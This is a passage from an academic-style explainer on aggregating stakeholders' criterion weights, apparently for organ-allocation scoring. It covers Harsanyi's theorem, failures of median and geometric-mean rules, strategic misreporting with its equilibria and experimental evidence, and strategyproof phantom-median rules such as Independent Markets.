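The second premise is open to doubt. Suppose there is one organ and two patients with equal claims. If the two outcomes are equally good collectively, the axioms imply that a coin toss is just as good as giving the organ to the first patient. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.

The weights b1 to bn are a bigger problem for using the formula. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, discuss three difficulties. Some weights could be zero or negative under a weaker version of the third premise, but the version above makes them all positive. The weights may not be unique without an extra assumption about the variety of people's preferences. They may also depend on the utilities themselves. Sen objected, as quoted in Mongin (1994), that in a real axiomatisation of utilitarianism the weights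 would be "determined independently of the utility functions to be aggregated". Greaves defends Harsanyi against other criticisms but accepts that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

An example shows why the theorem can't determine the weights. Person 1 gives option X a utility of 1 and option Y a utility of 0. Person 2 gives X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 0.6.

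| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Person 2, scale doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| New sum | 1 | 1.2 |

X wins at first, but Y wins if we multiply person 2's numbers by any factor above 5/3, such as 2. Doubling the numbers doesn't change how person 2 ranks any two lotteries, so expected utility theory treats both versions as the same preferences. Doubling a person's scale has the same effect as doubling their influence weight, so "equal influence" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scales.

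d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that the weights must be equal if one adds anonymity, the condition that swapping utilities between people makes no difference. But this assumes that 0.6 for one person is worth as much as 0.6 for another, which is the very thing in dispute. A different approach is to standardise the utilities, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) point to several theories in which particular normalisations determine the weights. If each person's worst option counts as 0 and best as 1, X and Y tie in the example. The drawback is that someone content with cheap food and someone who enjoys only caviar then count as equally well off when each gets their favourite.

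Requiring each stakeholder's weights to add up to 1 is also a form of normalisation. If ratings run from 0 to 1, an option with top ratings on every criterion scores 1 for every stakeholder, and one with bottom ratings scores 0. The difference between these two options is therefore treated as equally important to a patient who may die waiting and to a laboratory worker who tests tissue samples. If it matters five times as much to the patient, a true sum of utilities would give the patient's report five times the influence, but no one could tell this from the reported weights.

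### Combining the weight vectors

If stakeholders' utilities are weighted scores, adding them up is the same as averaging their weight vectors. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to combine people's preferences about AI systems, and cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason to consider only weighted sums. Other ways of combining the vectors can violate Arrow's mildest condition, that a unanimous preference should prevail.

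Suppose three stakeholders each give criterion A a weight of 0.2 and give the remaining 0.8 to a different one of B, C and D. Option P scores 1 on A and 0 on B, C and D. Option Q scores 0 on A and 0.5 on each of B, C and D.

| | A | B | C | D | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Stakeholder 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
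| Stakeholder 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Median, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three stakeholders give B no weight, so its median weight is 0, and the same is true of C and D. Only A has a nonzero median, and rescaling raises it from 0.2 to 1. P then beats Q by 1 to 0, even though all three stakeholders think Q is twice as good as P.

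The geometric mean fails here because a single zero reduces a criterion's collective weight to zero. AHP doesn't allow zeros, but the geometric mean can still fail without them. Suppose each participant rates their favourite of B, C and D as 3 times as important as A and 9 times as important as the other two, and A as 3 times as important as those two. These answers are perfectly consistent and stay within AHP's scale. Each participant's weights are about 0.21 on A, 0.64 on the favourite and 0.07 on each of the others. The geometric mean, rescaled, gives 0.32 to A and 0.23 to each of B, C and D. Now compare P with an option that scores 0.4 on each of B, C and D. Every participant prefers the new option, by 0.31 to 0.21, but P scores higher under the collective weights, by 0.32 to 0.27.

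Disagreement causes the trouble. The geometric mean of several numbers is never above their ordinary mean, and it falls further below as the numbers spread out. Criteria people disagree about therefore lose weight, and rescaling shifts that weight to criteria they agree about, even ones they all consider unimportant.

The ordinary mean can't do this. With influence weights p1 to pn, the collective gap between two options is

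W·(x − y) = p1·w1·(x − y) + ... + pn·wn·(x − y)

where wi is stakeholder i's weight vector and wi·(x − y) is the difference between that stakeholder's scores for x and y. If everyone prefers x, no term is negative, at least one is positive, and x wins.

Conversely, if the collective vector isn't a weighted average of the reports, a plane separates it from all of them, and that plane can be used to construct two options on which the collective vector contradicts a unanimous preference. So a rule that produces a single weight vector can avoid such contradictions for all possible options only if its result is always some weighted average of the reports, though the influence weights may vary from profile to profile.

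Unanimity is harder to respect when people submit rankings. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rules that combine people's rankings of options into a single ranking, which must be one that some linear score could produce. They prove that any such rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of options must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Ordinary voting rules can avoid this because their rankings don't have to fit a linear score.

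Unanimous agreement can still be a poor guide to what should happen. Two men may both want a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. But the stakeholders in the table differ in their values and need not disagree about any fact, so it is hard to see what could justify choosing P.

Maximin, which protects the worst-off person, respects unanimity when it works directly on the options' scores. If everyone scores x above y, the lowest score for x is also higher than the lowest for y. But no single weight vector can reproduce this rule. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about criterion 1 and another only about criterion 2. Maximin ranks an option that scores (0.5, 0.5) on the two criteria above options that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under any fixed weights, the balanced option's score is halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both. An organisation that wants maximin in this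 form therefore can't publish a single set of weights.

It could instead choose the vector that minimises the largest l1 distance to any stakeholder's reported vector. For the three stakeholders in the earlier example, who reported (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), this gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which is 0.4 from each. A weighted average that gives stakeholder 3 half of the total influence has the same result. The other rules' results are also weighted averages here, so none of them overrules a unanimous preference, but they imply different influence for stakeholder 3. Its share is a third under the mean, about 29% under the geometric mean and 12.5% under the rescaled median. The choice of rule can therefore change how much influence each stakeholder has, even if the organisers never discuss it.

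### Who should count for how much?

The simplest approach is to count everyone equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that works for any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in votes. The best argument for equal influence is that no official has to judge whose concerns are worth more, a judgement that would be hard to check. But counting participants equally doesn't give equal influence to everyone affected if some groups barely take part. In OPTN's exercise, very few participants were waiting for a lung.

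Weighting people by their stake has the strongest support from the theory of adding up utilities. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, in a choice between two options, total utility is highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. If three people would each lose 1 unit from a change and a fourth would gain 5, a majority rejects the change although it would raise the total by 2. Stakes are hard to measure, however, because this again requires comparing one person's gains with another's. People also have an incentive to exaggerate their stakes. A rough proxy, such as whether someone is on a waiting list, is harder to fake, but it misses differences among people on the list.

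Giving each group equal influence can correct for uneven turnout. It can also protect minorities, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite research showing that pooling everyone's feedback can give minority groups too little weight in AI systems. But the result depends on how officials define the groups. If OPTN had treated its four professional groups as one, patients would have had a third of the influence instead of a sixth. Wojtowicz and colleagues also examine an alternative that maximises total welfare subject to a limit on how much any group may lose. This protects a small group without making each of its members count many times over, though somebody still has to define the groups and set the limit.

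The case for giving experts more influence depends on there being a right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, their majority is more reliable than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If abilities differ, the most reliable rule weights each person's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is their chance of being right, assuming that both answers are equally likely beforehand. An expert who is right 90% of the time should then outvote five people who are each right 60% of the time.

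These calculations fail if the experts' errors are not independent, for instance because the experts all follow the same few opinion leaders. They also offer little guidance on values. A transplant surgeon's knowledge is a good reason to trust the surgeon's estimate of how long a patient will live with a new lung, which officials can use in the ratings. It is a much weaker reason to let the surgeon decide how many extra days of life for an adult would justify passing over a child.

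## How can a stakeholder shift the weights by misreporting?

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems take people's preferences as given. A real committee sees only the preferences people report, and a stakeholder who can guess the other reports may get a better result by misreporting their own.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known result on misreporting is a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It concerns rules that pick a winner from people's rankings of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it with five conditions:

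- Universal domain: the same as Arrow's unrestricted domain.
- Resoluteness: the rule always picks exactly one winner.
- Range: at least three different options can win.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- Strategyproofness: nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.

No rule meets all five. The Borda count, for instance, fails strategyproofness. In the earlier example, B led A by 11 points to 10 until one voter, whose first choice was A, moved B from second place to last. If that voter's original ranking was the true one, they made their favourite win by misreporting.

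Dropping a condition can remove the problem. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median of the ideal points is also strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked along a line.

The theorem guarantees that somebody could gain by misreporting in at least one profile, but it doesn't establish how often such profiles occur or how much there is to gain. It also doesn't directly cover stakeholders who want the collective weights to be close to their own in l1 distance, because they can't rank the possible weight vectors in just any order, as the universal domain condition requires. The theorem is more of a concern when stakeholders care only about which option wins. Gibbard's version covers any procedure, including one that collects weights. If stakeholders could rank the options in any order and at least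 three options could win, no procedure without a dictator can give every stakeholder a report that is always best for them.

### One stakeholder misreports

The earlier example is enough to show that a stakeholder can manipulate averaging by misreporting. The three stakeholders wanted weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the average was one third for each criterion. If stakeholder 1 reports (1, 0, 0) instead, the average becomes (0.5, 0.233, 0.267). Its distance from stakeholder 1's ideal falls from 0.333 to 0.133, and no other report could bring it lower. The result moves 0.2 further from stakeholder 2's ideal and 0.13 further from stakeholder 3's.

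Other simple rules are open to the same tactic:

| Rule | Honest result | Stakeholder 1 reports | New result | Distance from stakeholder 1's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.50, 0.23, 0.27) | 0.33 → 0.13 |
| Median on each criterion, rescaled | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.43, 0.29, 0.29) | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) | (0.861, 0.112, 0.027) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.32 → 0.00 |

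The geometric mean is the rule most vulnerable to misreporting. An average limits how far one person can pull the result, because a report can't go below zero. With a geometric mean, halving a tiny weight has the same proportional effect as halving a large one, so a stakeholder who knows the other reports can get exactly the weights they want, provided that all the reports are positive and the rule sets no minimum.

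Stakeholders who care about which option wins may do best by submitting a different report. Suppose four officials all honestly favour the original weights in the British example, but one of them stands to profit from option C. Under those weights, option A beats C by 85 to 78.5. If that official puts all the weight on criterion 2, the only one on which C does better, C wins by 83.9 to 82.5. If there were five officials and only one misreported in this way, A would still win, by 83.0 to 82.8.

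### Everyone misreports

If one stakeholder can gain by exaggerating, the others can respond. Suppose three stakeholders want the first of two criteria to have a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.2, which is what stakeholder 2 wants. Stakeholder 1 wants less and reports 0, so stakeholder 2 goes up to 0.3 to restore the average. Stakeholder 3 wants more and reports 0.6, stakeholder 2 drops to 0 in response, and stakeholder 3 goes up to 0.9. The reports are now 0, 0 and 0.9, and the average is 0.3. Stakeholders 1 and 2 would like it lower but can't report less than 0, and stakeholder 3 has the weight they wanted. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own report.

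For two criteria, *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) extends a general formula from earlier work on averaging. With n stakeholders, the equilibrium result is the median of their n ideals and the n − 1 fixed points 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. In this example, the ideals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the fixed points are 0.33 and 0.67, so the median is 0.3. The fixed points arise because everyone who wants more than the result reports 1 and everyone who wants less reports 0. If k people report 1 and the rest report 0, the average is k/n. Only someone whose ideal equals the result has a reason to report something in between.

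In a large group, one person's misreport has little effect on the weights, but many misreports together can have a large one. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas, 2022) describes 100 voters dividing a budget between two projects by averaging their proposals. Fifty want a 50–50 split and fifty want everything to go to the first project, so the honest average is 75–25. If one voter who wants 50–50 reports 0–100 instead, the average moves only to 74.5–25.5. If all fifty do so, it moves to 50–50, exactly the split they want. The other fifty can't counter this because they already assign the whole budget to the first project.

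Exaggeration can also cancel out. If each of the three stakeholders in the first example puts all the weight on their favourite criterion, the average is again one third for each criterion. This is an equilibrium too, and nobody has gained anything. But the officials have lost information, because they can't tell people who care slightly more about one criterion from people who care about nothing else.

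For three or more criteria, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) show in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* that if all ideals differ, at most one person in an equilibrium gives some weight to every criterion, and the collective weights match that person's ideal exactly. Everyone else reports at least one zero. But there may be several equilibria, and Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that some are inefficient, meaning that a different result would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

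### Misreporting in AHP

Under AHP's geometric mean, a participant who changes an answer from a to b multiplies the group's ratio by

(b/a)^(1/n)

With five participants, changing one answer from 2 to 9 multiplies the group's ratio by 4.5^(1/5), or about 1.35. If there are only two criteria and all five would honestly have said 2, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.7 and the first criterion's weight from 0.67 to 0.73. Among the 196 participants in OPTN's lung exercise, changing one answer all the way from 1/9 to 9 would have multiplied the ratio by only 1.02. The organisers get the same result whether they combine the answers or each person's weights, provided the weights also come from geometric means, as Kułakowski and Szybowski point out.

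A single answer matters less when there are more criteria. With six criteria, the same change from 2 to 9 by one of five participants raises the ratio between the two final weights by about 11%. To get the full 35%, the participant has to raise all five comparisons that involve the favoured criterion. Saaty's consistency check does not detect this, because someone who rates their favourite criterion 9 against everything else, and everything else as equal, is perfectly consistent.

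AHP's scale offers some protection. That participant's favourite gets 9/14 of their weight, about 64%, whereas someone who reports weights directly can give theirs 100%. The scale also rules out the misreport that gave stakeholder 1 their exact ideal under the geometric mean, because that misreport needs one weight to be more than 30 times another. Without such a limit, two stakeholders could keep countering each other with ever more extreme reports.

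The equilibrium formula for two criteria also applies to the geometric mean, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an ordinary average of logarithms. The fixed points are now spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1/9 and 9. For five participants they are about 0.27, 0.64, 1.55 and 3.74. Suppose the participants believe that the first criterion is 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 times as important as the second. If they all report honestly, the group ratio is 3.7. In equilibrium they report 1/9, 3, 9, 9 and 9, and the group ratio falls to 3. The three participants who want the highest ratios all exaggerate, but the group ratio is still lower than if everyone had been honest.

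Sasaki (2023), in *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons*, remarks that the large literature on group AHP has paid very little attention to strategic behaviour, and models the problem as a game. Operations researchers have developed methods for finding the criterion weights that would give an option a chosen rank, and for working out which answers a briber would need to get AHP experts to change. This work shows how someone could manipulate the process, but not how often people try.

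### What a manipulator needs to know

Under an average, a manipulator needs to know very little. If the organisers publish a provisional result and then let people revise their reports, the best new report on one of two criteria is

new report = old report + n × (ideal − result)

cut off at 0 and 1. Nobody needs to see the other reports, because the result and one's own report reveal their total. A panel that sets weights over several rounds, with feedback in between, therefore gives its members everything they need.

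A stakeholder who misreports without knowing what others will report runs more of a risk, especially as part of a large faction. Suppose 80 of 100 stakeholders want a weight of 0.5 on a criterion and the other 20 want 1. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.6. If all 80 report 0 to lower the average and the other 20 report 1, the result is 0.2, which is further from what the 80 want. To avoid overshooting, they would have to agree on how much to exaggerate.

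When the others are honest, a coalition can change a result that no member could change alone. In the British example, option C wins once just over a fifth of the participants put all their weight on criterion 2. They may not need to meet, since people with a shared interest, such as staff of similar transplant centres, can each exaggerate separately. But coalitions lose much of this advantage once everyone acts strategically. Louis and colleagues prove that, with two criteria, no group can improve on the equilibrium for all its members. Those who want a lower weight already report 0, and they can't make a deal with those who want a higher one.

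Other rules make the best misreport harder to find. In one of Puppe and Rollmann's examples, five people divide 100 units between three projects by taking the median for each project and rescaling. One of them wants (20, 20, 60) but would get (12.5, 12.5, 75) by reporting honestly. Reporting (35, 35, 30) produces exactly (20, 20, 60), but finding this misreport takes some work and requires knowing the other reports fairly precisely. For certain voting rules, computer scientists have proved that finding a successful misreport is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case. This is somewhat reassuring for large elections, but much less relevant to a committee choosing weights for six criteria, particularly if it averages the reports.

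### How often do people misreport?

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) notes that models of averaging give conflicting predictions about how much people will exaggerate, then tests the question in an experiment. Two later experiments compared averages with medians.

Louis and colleagues recruited 135 students in Cyprus, who voted in groups of five for up to 80 rounds. Each round, a group chose a number from 1 to 100, and each member earned more the closer that number was to a personal target. Everyone could see all the targets and watch the votes change in real time. Some groups used the mean of the votes, some the median, and some a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest votes before averaging.

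| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a participant's target to their vote | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the participant with the middle target | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| From the honest result to the actual result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| From the equilibrium result to the actual result | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

Under both the ordinary mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale, and the results were closer to those predicted for strategic voting than for honest voting. Trimming hardly reduced misreporting, which it is usually meant to discourage. An extreme vote still helps the voter when the organisers discard it, because it saves the next most extreme vote from being discarded. People also misreported under the median, but the vote that decided the result was nearly honest.

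Puppe and Rollmann had 120 students in Karlsruhe divide money between three projects, which is closer to setting weights. Only 6% of votes were exactly honest under the mean, compared with 19% under the rescaled median. Participants quickly learned to exaggerate. When they knew only their own ideal division, the share of honest votes under the mean fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding one role in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. Nearly half of the votes after the first round were the best reply to the previous result.

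Much of the misreporting behind the 19% under the median was pointless rather than strategic. About 60% of the votes were best replies to honest voting by the others, and for most participants many different votes, honest and dishonest, led to the same result. None of the participants who could have gained from the hidden way to manipulate the rescaled median found it. Average payoffs were about 18% higher under the median than under the mean, even though the researchers had chosen the ideals so that both rules had the same main equilibrium.

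Misreporting is probably less of a problem in a typical public exercise than in these experiments. Participants had clear targets, earned money for reaching them and got immediate feedback, and nobody had to defend a vote to colleagues. A patient who fills in one online form has much less chance to learn, but professional bodies that take part in every revision of a score are more like the students in the later rounds.

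*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) provides evidence from outside the laboratory, using 29,383 scores that judges gave in freeski halfpipe, where athletes perform tricks on skis. Until the 2018/19 season, the final score for a run was the average of five judges' scores. Judges gave athletes from their own country 0.37 points out of 100 more than the other judges gave for the same run, which raised the final score by about 0.07 points. In men's competitions, the judge from the athlete's country gave the highest score 28% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased judge.

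Then the ski federation enlarged the panels and began to drop the highest and lowest scores. The favouritism fell by 0.24 points to 0.13, too little to distinguish from zero. Krumer and colleagues conclude that trimming made judges more sincere, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The drop is not statistically significant in the full data, though it is in the men's finals, and an automatic alert for outlying scores was introduced at about the same time. Some judges may also sincerely prefer their compatriots' style.

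If the effect is real, concern for reputation may explain why trimming worked better with the judges on the slopes than with the students in Cyprus. The federation publishes every judge's score and marks the ones it drops, so judges who favour compatriots risk being seen to do so. The students faced no such risk because they didn't know who else was in their group.

### Is misreporting always harmful?

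The philosophers Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some strategic voting is unobjectionable. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, supporters of Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning in 2000, voted for Al Gore as a compromise because they preferred him to George W. Bush. This defence doesn't carry over well to averaged weights, because a stakeholder who reports (1, 0, 0) is asking for a result they don't want and counting on the others to prevent it.

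Exaggeration would be a useful way to show how much people care if only those with a lot at stake exaggerated. Weights that add up to 1 hide differences in stakes, and a patient who could die waiting can make up for this by exaggerating. But an average doesn't penalize exaggeration, so someone with a mild preference has the same reason to report an extreme as someone whose life depends on the result. Extreme reports therefore mostly show who was willing to misreport and knew that it would help. The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives cranks power "in proportion to their crankiness". In a weighting exercise, experienced participants are more likely than cranks to gain, at the expense of those who took the question literally.

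## Which rules make misreporting pointless, and what do they cost?

Stakeholders can gain by exaggerating when their reports are averaged, because every change in a report moves the result. With a median, most changes to a person's report have no effect, and the rest move the result away from what that person wants. The best-known strategyproof rules for setting weights use this property of the median. They prevent gains from misreporting if stakeholders want the collective weights to be close to their own, but much of what people report has no effect on the result, and none of the rules is both fully efficient and fair to minorities.

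### Medians for two criteria

With only two criteria, the weight on the first determines the other. The three stakeholders from the last section want a weight of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on criterion 1, so the median is 0.2. Stakeholder 1 wants a lower result, but reporting 0 changes nothing because their honest report is already below the median. Only a report above 0.2 could change the result, and it would raise it. Similarly, stakeholder 3 wants a higher result but could only lower it, and stakeholder 2 already gets the weight they want. This holds for any single-peaked preferences, so it doesn't matter whether a stakeholder dislikes an excess more than a shortfall.

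Moulin's 1980 result covers a family of such rules. The organisers add n + 1 fixed votes, called phantoms, to the n real ones and take the median of them all. According to Freeman and colleagues, these are the only continuous strategyproof rules that treat all stakeholders alike when there are two criteria. Continuous means that a tiny change in the reports never makes the result jump. The rule depends on where the phantoms are placed. If they are all at 0.5, they outnumber the real votes and the result is always 0.5. If half are at 0 and half at 1, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the real votes.

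A drawback of the ordinary median is that it can ignore a large minority. If 51 stakeholders want all the weight on criterion 1 and 49 want it all on criterion 2, criterion 1 gets everything. A proportional rule splits the weight 51 to 49, as the average does. For a median to do this, the organisers have to space the phantoms evenly, at 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. When k of the n stakeholders report a weight of 1 for criterion 1 and the rest report 0, the median is always a phantom, and proportionality requires that phantom to be at k/n. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) proves that this uniform-phantom rule is the only continuous rule for two criteria that is both strategyproof and proportional, whatever kind of single-peaked preferences people have.

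The evenly spaced phantoms are the same fixed points that appeared in the equilibrium of averaging. For ideals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the uniform-phantom rule gives 0.3, the same result as averaging when stakeholders report strategically. Under the uniform-phantom rule, stakeholders no longer need to exaggerate or guess what others will report, and the organisers get honest reports, but the result is no closer to the honest average than it was with strategic reports.

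That gap can be large. In the earlier example of 100 voters and two projects, the average of the honest votes is 75–25, but the uniform-phantom rule gives 50–50, an l1 distance of 0.5. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this is the worst case for the rule and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller distance from the average.

### Moving the phantoms

With three or more criteria, the median weights for each criterion may not add up to 1. The stakeholders in the main example want (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.8. Dividing each median by 0.8 makes the weights add up to 1 but, as the last section showed, gives stakeholder 1 a reason to exaggerate.

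Freeman and colleagues adjust the phantoms instead of the medians:

1. Place all n + 1 phantoms at 0. Every median is then 0.
2. Raise the phantoms gradually, along paths fixed before anyone reports. The same phantoms apply to every criterion.
3. Stop when the medians add up to 1. These are the collective weights.

As a formula, the weight on criterion j is

Wj = median(w1j, ..., wnj, f0(t), ..., fn(t))

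where w1j to wnj are the reports on that criterion, f0(t) to fn(t) are the positions of the phantoms at time t, and t is chosen so that W1 + ... + Wm = 1. The total rises without jumps from 0 to at least 1, so a stopping time always exists. If there are several, they all give the same weights.

Different paths give different rules. In the version called Independent Markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise:

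fk(t) = min((n − k)·t, 1)

With three stakeholders, they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t until they reach the cap of 1. In the example, the medians develop like this:

| t | Phantoms | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
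| 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The result is one third each, the same as the average. But if stakeholder 1 reports (1, 0, 0) instead, the result doesn't change. Their report on criterion 1 was already above one third and their other two were already below, so making them more extreme doesn't move any median.

A misreport can change the collective weight on a criterion only by crossing it, for example by going from below it to above it. Suppose stakeholder 1 tries to lower the weight on criterion 3 by overstating criterion 2, and reports (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the phantoms stayed where they were, the weight on criterion 2 would rise from 0.33 to 0.5, which is 0.17 further from the 0.3 that stakeholder 1 wants. The weights would then sum to 1.17, so the phantoms have to stop earlier, and the result is (0.3, 0.467, 0.233). This adjustment helps stakeholder 1 on criteria 2 and 3 and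 hurts them on criterion 1, for a net gain of 0.1. The misreport still increases the distance from their ideal from 0.33 to 0.4.

The general proof has the same two steps. First, with the phantoms fixed, a misreport can only move medians away from the stakeholder's ideal. Second, the phantoms move to bring the total back to 1, which shifts the medians by no more than the misreport did. Even if that whole shift is toward the ideal, the result is no closer to it than under a truthful report. The proof holds for every set of phantom paths, but it relies on l1 distance, in which a gain of 0.1 on one criterion offsets a loss of 0.1 on another.

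Independent Markets is named for an equivalent description based on market prices. Freeman and colleagues also describe it as a game, which is easier to explain to participants. Each stakeholder has one credit per criterion and can spend all, some or none of it on that criterion. The weights are proportional to the credits spent. The game has only one set of equilibrium weights, the same set that Independent Markets produces. In the example, each stakeholder spends a credit on the one criterion they consider underweighted, so each criterion gets one credit and a third of the weight.

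The game also shows that the rule often uses only whether a stakeholder wants more or less than the result, and discards how much more or less. In early simulations, Freeman and colleagues found that Independent Markets tended to pull the weights towards equality.

### Efficiency, fairness or both?

An older strategyproof rule chooses the weights with the smallest total l1 distance from all the reports. This maximises the stakeholders' total welfare if each judges the weights by their distance from his or her own report. Freeman and colleagues show that this rule also belongs to their family, provided it breaks ties in favour of the most equal weights. Its phantoms move one at a time, each going from 0 to 1 before the next one starts.

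The welfare-maximising rule favours majorities. When two of three stakeholders want everything on A and the third wants everything on B, it gives (1, 0), while Independent Markets gives (2/3, 1/3). The total distance from the stakeholders' preferences is 2 under (1, 0) and 2.67 under (2/3, 1/3), so on this measure ignoring the minority is better for the group as a whole. The welfare-maximising rule can also be unstable. If a large group is evenly split between A and B, one more stakeholder can decide the entire result, whereas under Independent Markets one person's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

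Independent Markets has a different weakness. Its results can be inefficient (not Pareto optimal). If two stakeholders want (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), it returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), even though both wanted 0.8 on the first criterion. Weights of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would be closer to both ideals.

The result can also lead to a bad decision, because (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) isn't a weighted average of the two reports. Suppose one option scores 0.5 on criterion 1 and 0 on the other two, while another scores 0 on criterion 1 and 1 on the other two. Both stakeholders rate the first option at 0.4 and the second at 0.2, but under the collective weights the second wins by 0.4 to 0.3.

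Could a better rule avoid both problems? Brandt and colleagues prove that with at least three criteria and three stakeholders, no rule is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and proportional, if people judge results by l1 distance. The same is true if they judge them by the largest gap on any single criterion. The last step of the l1 proof concerns three stakeholders with these ideals for criteria A, B and C:

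- Stakeholder 1: (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- Stakeholder 2: (0, 1, 0)
- Stakeholder 3: (0, 1/2, 1/2)

Suppose stakeholder 3 reports (0, 0, 1) instead. If stakeholder 1 also changed its report, to (1, 0, 0), proportionality would require a weight of 1/3 on each option. Given that result, strategyproofness requires that when stakeholder 1 is honest, A gets between 1/6 and 1/3 and C gets at most 1/3. Pareto optimality requires at least 1/2 on B, since otherwise moving some weight from A to B would help stakeholder 2 and harm nobody. Comparing this case with one in which stakeholder 1 wants (1/4, 3/4, 0) leaves (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) as the only possible weights.

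This result is 1/3 away from stakeholder 3's true ideal, so the honest result can't be further away than that and must give C at least 1/3. Likewise, stakeholder 1 could get within 1/3 of their ideal by reporting (1, 0, 0), so the honest result must give C at most 1/6, which contradicts the first requirement.

A rule can combine any two of Pareto optimality, proportionality and strategyproofness. Independent Markets is not Pareto optimal, the welfare-maximising rule is not proportional, and a rule based on multiplying people's utilities is not strategyproof. With only two criteria or only two stakeholders, a rule can have all three properties.

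Pareto optimality is probably the easiest of the three to give up. In this setting it concerns distances between weight vectors, so a rule can satisfy it and still overrule a unanimous preference between two options. Even the welfare-maximising rule, which is Pareto optimal, can do this. Suppose three stakeholders want the weights (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The rule returns (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). An option that scores 1 on the first criterion and 0 on the others then beats one that scores (0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1) by 0.4 to 0.3, although all three stakeholders prefer the second.

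### The price of proportionality

Cembrano and colleagues calculate how much total welfare a proportional rule has to sacrifice in the worst case. They measure a stakeholder's welfare by the overlap between the collective weights and their own, and compare the highest possible total with the total under the proportional rule. For m criteria, the worst-case ratio of the two is

(√m + 1)/2

which is 1.5 for four criteria, about 1.7 for six and 2 for nine.

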